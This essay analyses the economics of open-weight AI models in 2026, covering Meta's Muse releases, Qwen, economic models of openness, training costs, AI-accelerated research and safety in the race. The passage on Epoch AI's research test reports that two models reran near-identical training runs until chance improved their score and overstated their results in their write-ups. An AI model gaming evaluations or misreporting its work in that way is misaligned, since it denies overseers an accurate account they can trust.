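Four months later, on August 10, Meta started publishing weights again with Muse Glimmer, a small model distilled from Muse. Hugging Face (2026), the main site for sharing open models, noted that the model's license lets anyone use it commercially. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, promised more open models and called for lower US barriers to them, according to Reuters' *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* (2026).

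In October Meta published a much larger model, with 816 billion weights, described in *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). Its license has "limited commercial terms" that let many developers use the model for free, so some presumably have to pay or ask permission. The model appears to be a form of Muse Spark 1.2, and Meta's developer site already lists version 1.3. Meta has returned to open weights, but with more restrictions and without opening its newest model.

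Meta can afford this because advertising pays for its research. *Meta Sparks A Price War*, about an earlier version of Muse Spark, quotes Zuckerberg's complaint that other laboratories' pricing "is very extreme and has very high margins". Cheap or free models put pressure on those margins without threatening Meta's advertising income. Google had a similar reason to give away Android. However, Meta had the same advertising business when it closed Muse Spark in April, so this motive does not guarantee that it will keep publishing weights.

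### Chinese developers and OpenAI

Alibaba, the Chinese internet company, publishes many of its Qwen models and charges customers to run them on its cloud service. By August 2026, developers had published more than 150,000 modified Qwen models on Hugging Face, a figure cited in *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025). Moonshot and Z.ai sell subscriptions for programming with their models. Interconnects reports high demand for these plans, since most people prefer a cheap, convenient service to running the models themselves.

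Free release also brings attention, which helps a startup raise money and can win it many users without a marketing campaign. But a developer can't count on getting credit when others build on its model. When Cursor launched Composer 2, a programmer inspecting its traffic found within a day that it used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, according to Heavybit's *The Base Layer Will Be Open*. A Cursor employee then confirmed this and said about a quarter of the computing behind Composer 2 had gone into the Kimi model.

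OpenAI published two gpt-oss models in August 2025 and kept its flagship models closed. A weaker free model takes few sales from a flagship, and it may keep some developers from moving to a free Chinese model. OpenAI can stop publishing such models without losing its main business.

### When does it pay to open a model?

Giving a model away seems to cost its developer more at first than it brings in. *Competing for the Future of AI* (Jamison and Yu, 2026), a University of Florida paper, uses Hugging Face data and developers' documentation to make a preliminary estimate that the immediate benefits of openness cover less than half of its immediate costs. Jamison and Yu attribute the rest to future gains, because a developer learns from the people who adapt its model and uses that knowledge to make the next one better and more popular.

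Jamison and Yu infer the future gains. They assume that each developer chooses the level of openness that maximizes its own profits, and they set the costs of openness so that their economic model matches what developers actually did. They then calculate how much future value would justify those choices. If a company opened an AI model for another reason, such as selling chips or pleasing a government, Jamison and Yu could mistake that motive for an expectation of better models.

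Xu and colleagues study how a developer keeps a business customer that could later switch to a competitor's model. The customer learns to adapt the first model more cheaply by using it, which is a reason to stay. The tools and information that the developer publishes also help the customer, but they make the competitor's model easier to adopt too. The developer's best choice depends on how much the customer learns:

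| What the customer learns from use | Developer's fee | Openness | Customer's later choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little | High | Full | Switches |
| More | High | Restricted | Stays |
| A great deal | Low | Greater, but still partial | Stays |

In the first case, keeping the customer would cost too much, so the developer earns what it can before the customer leaves. In the last, the customer has so much experience with the model that the developer can make it more open without losing the customer. The developer collects a fee however open the model is, which fits Muse Spark Open's license better than that of a model any cloud company may host for free.

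Gold proposes making companies publish the weights of every model they offer. Xu and colleagues find that compulsory full openness can lead a developer to stop trying to keep its customers and raise its fee, so that customers do less with the model at first. But they hold the quality of the underlying models fixed, so their result can't show whether Gold's law would slow progress on the most advanced models.

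Qiu, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation*, found that developers generally prefer to keep an AI model closed as its performance rises. In their analysis, a second company adapts the developer's AI model for a particular use. Let α be the AI model's original performance, c its running cost per unit of performance, δ the developer's share of the income if the model is closed, and ε the reputational value the developer gains per unit of performance if it is open. Without regulation, the developer gains ε(1 − c)/2 − (1 − ε)α from full openness and (δ − c)α from an almost fully closed release.

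If c is 0.1 and both δ and ε are 0.5, a developer gains more from openness when α is below 0.25 and more from a closed release when α is above it. Openness becomes less attractive as α rises partly because Qiu and colleagues assume that it costs more to document a stronger model and manage its risks. Without that cost, openness would be the better choice at every level of performance in this example. The prediction therefore depends on release being expensive or on reputation being worth clearly less than sales.

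Several recent decisions fit the prediction. In mid-November 2026 Alibaba launched its most advanced model, Qwen4-Max, without publishing the weights, according to Bloomberg's *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026). Meta and OpenAI also keep their newest models closed. Heavybit expects most Chinese developers to do the same eventually. The main exception is Moonshot, which published the weights of its best model, K3.1 Pro.

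A developer that stops publishing its best model is still in the race. Alibaba now competes with OpenAI and Anthropic as a seller of closed models, and Jaisingh and colleagues found that closed companies with similar products can push each other to invest more. So if free developers close their models as they approach the frontier, they may speed up the race, although they were expected to slow it.

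### Linux, Chromium or generic drugs?

| Free or cheap product | Who pays for it | How they earn the money back | If the largest funder left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linux | Many companies | Hardware, cloud computing and services | Others could continue the shared work |
| Android and Chromium | Mainly Google | Mostly search advertising | Others would have the code but need far more engineers |
| Generic drugs | Each manufacturer | Sales of the drug | Another company could make the same molecule |
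| Open-weight models | Several companies, each for its own model | Chips, cloud computing, subscriptions and advertising | Its latest model would remain available but soon fall behind |

Open models are most like several Androids, each with its own sponsor. Their supply is safer than Chromium's because Moonshot could carry on if Meta stopped. But unlike Linux's contributors, the sponsors don't build one shared product. As Jamison and Yu point out, people who adapt an open AI model mainly help its owner make its next model. If the owner never trains another, much of that help is wasted.

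The closest thing to Linux is the Nemotron Coalition, which Nvidia started in March 2026. Members including Cursor, Mistral and Thinking Machines help with training data, model design and testing, according to 박. The startup Prime Intellect has supplied 300,000 simulated environments for Nemotron 4. Nvidia still provides the computing power, so the project would be hard to continue without Nvidia.

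Companies that run open models for customers resemble generic drug makers, because they earn money from each sale without paying for the original research. Together AI and Fireworks, for example, both host Muse Spark Open. Such companies will offer free models for as long as customers want them, but their revenue does not fund new models unless the developer gets a share.

### If training cost ten times as much

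Rising costs have already pushed out one developer. Poolside, a US startup that released the open model Laguna, had six weeks in late 2025 to raise $2 billion for a cluster of 40,000 Nvidia chips. It missed the deadline and lost the cluster. In a letter to investors quoted in TNW's *Nvidia pays Poolside $6bn to license its model factory*, the company estimated that 10,000 to 20,000 of those chips would have been enough to rival the frontier, but that the following year's frontier would need a cluster more than ten times larger. Poolside stopped building frontier models, and in August 2026 Nvidia agreed to license its software and offer jobs to 109 of its staff.

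If training costs rose tenfold, other startups would probably have to close their models, find a rich partner or give up. Nvidia could pay for longer, but it too would have to reconsider. If its computing bill rose from $6 billion a year to $60 billion, it would need about $80 billion in extra sales to cover it, or a fifth of its current revenue. Interconnects expects the field to narrow to a few developers for this reason, and considers Nvidia the only one with an obvious financial reason to stay open.

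A company that doubted it could afford its next model would have less reason to publish its current one. Suppose that publishing costs the company $100 million in lost sales and brings in $40 million immediately. It then needs $60 million in later benefits to break even. If those benefits depend on the next model, and the company has only an even chance of affording it, they must be worth $120 million if the company does build it.

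Free models would probably not disappear, because a developer can save money by staying further behind the leading models. Kimi K2.5 took far less computing than GPT-5, by Epoch AI's estimates. But a longer delay gives closed companies more time to earn back what they spend. In the earlier example with models costing $1 billion each, lengthening the delay from three months to six made investment profitable again.

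## Is leading in AI worth more than leading in software or drugs?

A company three months ahead of a free rival can still pay for its next model if those months are valuable enough. Most of what Sun, Microsoft and Merck gained from having a better product came from customers. A leading AI company may gain in other ways too. Its best model can help build the next one, and a government may want its country's companies to lead even if they lose money.

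### When is a model good enough?

Many buyers of server software wanted a system that ran their programs reliably on cheap machines. Once Linux did that, a better system was worth little more to them, and the 600 new features in Solaris 10 did not bring back Sun's old income. In the example based on Taylor's model, the free AI model is worth 10 a day to a customer, the company's present model 14 and its upgrade 20. Suppose instead that the customer's job is so simple that no model can be worth more than 12. The customer will then pay at most 2 a day for either of the company's models, so the upgrade earns nothing extra, and will pay nothing once the free model is also worth 12.

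Many jobs people give to AI have a limit like this, and the cost of reaching it falls quickly. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* estimates that a given level of AI ability gets about 40 times cheaper each year. At that rate, a job that costs $1,000 today would cost about $400 in three months and $25 in a year, so a customer who can wait has little reason to buy the newest model. OpenAI also calls the gap between what AI can do and how most people use it "immense", which suggests many people would hardly notice a better model.

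Customers can give a better AI model harder work, whereas a better web server mostly delivers the same pages. Small improvements also matter more in long jobs. If a job has 20 steps and every one must be right, a model that succeeds at 95% of steps finishes the job 36% of the time, while one that succeeds at 99% finishes it 82% of the time. A business that has to find and redo the failures might pay several times as much for the second model.

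Anthropic's sales suggest that many customers still want the best models. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews the document Anthropic filed before selling shares to the public. Anthropic's revenue was $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 45% in three months, although Kimi K3 was available for most of that time. Growth had slowed, which Mowshowitz links to customers' dislike of several Claude models and the strength of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. If that is right, customers were choosing between expensive models on quality, which they would have little reason to do if a free one were good enough.

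Mowshowitz also mentions concerns about how long Anthropic keeps Fable users' data, and a possible summer dip in use. The revenue figure combines revenue from old and new models, so it doesn't show how much customers paid for the newest ones. The share of sales from models less than three months old would be better evidence.

The number of customers who need the best model matters as much as what each will pay. In the June passage excerpted by Willison (2026), Ball wrote that companies building AI data centers assume they can sell to practically the whole world. Ball argued that nobody would spend $100 billion on a data center to serve a hundred companies. If free models satisfied everyone except a few banks and laboratories, those customers might value the best models highly but still be unable to fund them.

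There is no clear sign that frontier AI spending has fallen since strong open models appeared. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing at roughly $800 billion and expects the company to need more. But open models could still have slowed the growth in spending, since other changes pushed it up over the same period: demand grew, investors supplied more money and AI began to help with research. Anthropic's commitments also include computing to serve customers, and it may have made some of them before it knew how good open models would become. And if spending by closed companies helps open developers improve, for instance through distillation, then spending and the quality of open models will rise together even if open models discourage investment.

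### Can a lead grow?

An AI company can use its newest model, even before releasing it, to write code and run experiments for the next one, whereas Microsoft could not use Internet Explorer 6 to write Internet Explorer 7. Suppose two companies follow the same path three months apart, and each improves by 12 points a year on some benchmark. The follower is then 3 points behind. If AI assistance doubles the speed of both, the follower is still three months behind, but the gap is now 6 points. The delay grows only if the follower can't repeat what the leader did, perhaps because it has fewer chips.

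According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's core business plan is "closing the loop", meaning AI that improves itself (recursive self-improvement, or RSI), and the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails. A company that believes this has a reason to train a better model even if competition from free models removes most of the income from selling it. Training still requires money, but Anthropic had $131 billion on hand.

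METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, spent 11 weeks examining whether AI was already speeding up Anthropic's research, reviewing internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR's estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old speed, depending on how it analyzed the tests, and fell to 1.4 when it included other companies' models. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning.

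Doubling the speed of progress would take far more than doubling the speed of researchers, as Cotra (2026) calculates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. A model's ability depends on the computing used to train it, multiplied by how efficiently the training methods use that computing. If computing and methods have contributed equally to past growth, and computing keeps growing at its old rate, methods must improve three times as fast for overall progress to double.

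Finding better methods also takes researchers' work and chips for experiments. If these matter equally, discoveries increase with the square root of the work, so tripling the rate takes nine times as much work. Cotra's range is four to nine times as much, rising to perhaps ten because the easiest discoveries get used up. Anthropic's staff informally reported a speedup of about 12 times. By this arithmetic, a rival with as many chips would not fall far behind just because its AI assistant was somewhat worse.

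The acceleration may also have a simpler cause. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company started using large-scale reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) to teach them to reason through problems. A comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024) suggests that Anthropic got the same benefit a year or so later. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures by April and attributed it to reasoning models. A one-time gain like this could put a company ahead but would not make its lead keep growing.

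### Could a model invent a training method?

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an October 2026 test by Epoch AI of whether models could carry out a complete piece of AI research alone. Epoch AI gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 each 3,000 hours of chip time and no internet access. Each had to invent a technique for the later stages of training that would beat a strong existing one. Epoch AI compared the results with a method that people had recently published and neither model had seen, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.

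On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of the human method's improvement, apparently by copying older ideas. Its method also slowed training, and adjusting for that reduced the figure to 15%. Fable 5's method did not improve performance. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and their write-ups overstated their results. GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, which had probably seen the published method in training, did not match it either.

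This was only one invention, and Owen and Bye note that recent models score far better than those of a year earlier. The result is also compatible with METR's, because a model that can't run a project alone can still save researchers a lot of time. People would still choose the questions and check the answers, which may be the hardest parts to hand over. In another METR test, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff judged useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

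Other limits could slow progress even if models learn to do this work. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* lists shortages of computing power and the need for data from real-world experiments. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration at Anthropic, but Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) points out that Anthropic redacted that analysis. At OpenAI, experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* notes that researchers also had more computing power by then.

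Scores on standard tests may exaggerate how useful the models are inside these companies. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates based on such scores with data on real work at OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the estimated task length was 33 times what OpenAI's models could complete in practice and 41 times what Google's could.

### OpenAI's pretraining data

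A developer first trains a model to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection, a stage called pretraining. Later stages teach it to follow instructions and solve problems. On November 22, OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's record of how well its models predict text after pretraining (Pachocki 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). The measure is log-perplexity, the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the piece of text that actually came next, so a lower value means better prediction.

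In an analysis for METR, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) examined the figures for 13 models that OpenAI tested on some of its own code, which it had kept out of training. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, then by 0.156 a year, or 7.1 times as fast. If the logarithms are natural, the typical probability the models gave to the correct next piece of text rose by about 2% a year at first and 17% a year afterwards.

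AI assistance could have caused this, but so could catching up. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) argues that OpenAI had failed for two years to make larger pretraining runs work, then applied two years of ordinary research all at once around March 2026. This fits well with the data in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026), which show that pretraining hardly improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. Mowshowitz adds that the test set is small and that the measure leaves out later training. As an example of what the measure can miss, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 were about equally good at predicting text but scored 127 and 149 for capability.

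In October, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra shared the top score on Epoch AI's index. Mantell and Stewart put Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 166, three points behind and the closest Google had been since February. These scores suggest that AI assistance does not yet make leads grow quickly, since one company should be pulling away if it did. The companies all have AI assistants and huge numbers of chips, so they may be speeding up together. Their unreleased models could be further apart, however.

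Companies with fewer chips might still fall behind, because some methods work much better in large training runs. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) gives a hypothetical example of a method that makes a small run 1.1 times as efficient and a run 100,000 times larger four times as efficient. An open developer could copy such a method but gain much less from it than a rival that can afford larger runs.

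### A prize that free models don't shrink

Wei Dai replied to Taylor that open models could strengthen national reasons to race even where they weaken commercial ones. A government that is far behind may decide it can't catch up and instead spend its money on protecting itself from other countries' AI. A strong open model lets that government's researchers learn enough to get near the frontier, so joining the race starts to look worthwhile.

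Taylor objected that the same could be true of a company that is behind. Dai answered that an open model also reduces what the company can earn, which matters much less to a government. A government might believe that the first country to get far enough ahead would win an economic, cultural or military contest against everyone else.

Some invented figures illustrate the difference. Suppose catching up costs $200 billion and gives a 10% chance of a prize worth $1 trillion. The expected prize is $100 billion, which is less than the cost, so neither a government nor a company should try. Now suppose an open model cuts the cost to $100 billion and doubles the chance to 20%. The government's expected prize rises to $200 billion, so it joins. For a company, the open model also cuts the prize to, say, $300 billion. Its expected prize is only $60 billion, so it stays out.

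Dai described what a government might reasonably do but gave no example of one that had done it. Open models could also discourage a government that already leads, since a large lead is harder to keep when others can learn from free models. Security concerns can even make racing less profitable. In June, Ball complained about US government limits on who could use frontier models, because every week of delay shortened the period in which a company could recover its costs.

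Governments regulated drugs and sued Microsoft, but none had reason to fear that a country with a better browser or cholesterol drug would dominate the rest. If national motives are strong in the AI race, we could use the earlier cases to predict correctly what companies will do for profit and still fail to predict much of the race.

### Winner takes all

*Why Open Source?* (Mladenovic, Courville and Gidel, 2026) models a race in which each player, a company or country, has a payoff equal to its final position minus that of its best rival. Player i reaches position dᵢ alone. If it opens its model, it gains δᵢ from outside improvements, recruitment and reputation, and each rival j gains Δᵢⱼ from learning how the model works. Player i should therefore open its model only if δᵢ is at least as large as the improvement in the best rival's position.

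Suppose A is at 100, B at 95 and C at 70, and any player that opens its model gains 6. If C opens its model, A gains 2 and B gains 4. C rises to 76 and its best rival, A, rises to 102, so C's deficit shrinks from 30 to 26. If A opens its model instead, B gains 9 and C gains 20. A rises to 106 but B rises to 104, so A's lead falls from 5 to 2. C should therefore open its model and A should not. The 20 points that C would gain don't affect A's decision, because C would still be behind B.

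The model therefore predicts that players far behind will open their AI models while leaders keep theirs closed, which roughly fits Moonshot and OpenAI. If players can open their models partly, for example by publishing weights but not data, the game always has a stable outcome, in which nobody gains by changing strategy alone. If they must choose between fully open and fully closed, Mladenovic and colleagues prove that finding a stable outcome with at least one open model is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case quickly.

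Despite its name, the model doesn't give the winner everything. A lead of 5 is worth 3 more than a lead of 2, and the prize doesn't jump once the lead is large enough, as it does in Dai's account. The model also assumes that the gains from different releases simply add up and that everyone knows how large they are. Progress made without outside help is fixed, so the model can't show whether a free rival makes a leader invest more. It also leaves out revenue and safety. Mladenovic and colleagues treat the outcome with the most total scientific progress as socially best, but that is the wrong measure if faster progress is dangerous.

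### Who pays for haste?

When Google and its rivals raced to make JavaScript faster in 2008, the worst likely result of a rushed release was a crash or a security flaw that an update could fix. Drug companies can do much more harm, but even if they hurry their research, they still have to show regulators that a new drug is safe and effective before selling it. So a fall in research spending in those industries mostly hurt future users, while in AI it might also protect people from a dangerous model.

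Because a company bears only part of the cost of an accident, it may take a risk that society would refuse. Suppose that releasing a model three months early earns $900 million but adds a 1% chance of an accident that does $200 billion of damage. The expected damage is $2 billion. If the company would lose at most $20 billion before going bankrupt, its own expected cost is only $200 million, so it expects to profit from releasing early. Fear of a rival makes the early release more attractive without reducing the damage. AI can also pose risks before release, if a company uses a model it doesn't fully understand to design the next one.

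The leading companies accept much of this argument. Writing for Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) says that, given uncertainty about whether AI will do what people want, "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight". Pachocki had proposed that companies agree on limits based partly on pretraining results, and cross each one only when they could better understand and monitor their models. But a company that slows down alone may just lose its place. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing to mean that the company will let outside evaluators in but won't slow development unless the whole industry does. Lorica reports, from Anthropic's response, that a limit on pretraining might also push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which has its own safety problems.

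Competition and wide access could also make AI safer. Mladenovic and colleagues cite the arguments that publishing software lets outsiders inspect it and find more security flaws, and that open models help prevent a monopoly. Researchers outside large laboratories can examine an open model's weights directly instead of relying on its developer's account. Competition can reward safety too, if customers can recognize it. After Internet Explorer's security failures, many people switched to Firefox, and Microsoft rebuilt its browser team.

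These benefits are easiest to get when people notice a fault early and can repair it. Mozilla could send a corrected browser to its users, but the developer of an open-weight model can't make everyone replace a dangerous copy, and some people may want it because it is dangerous. Outside inspection can still reveal a problem before a more capable model has it too, but it helps less if developers release the next model before anyone has finished studying the last one.
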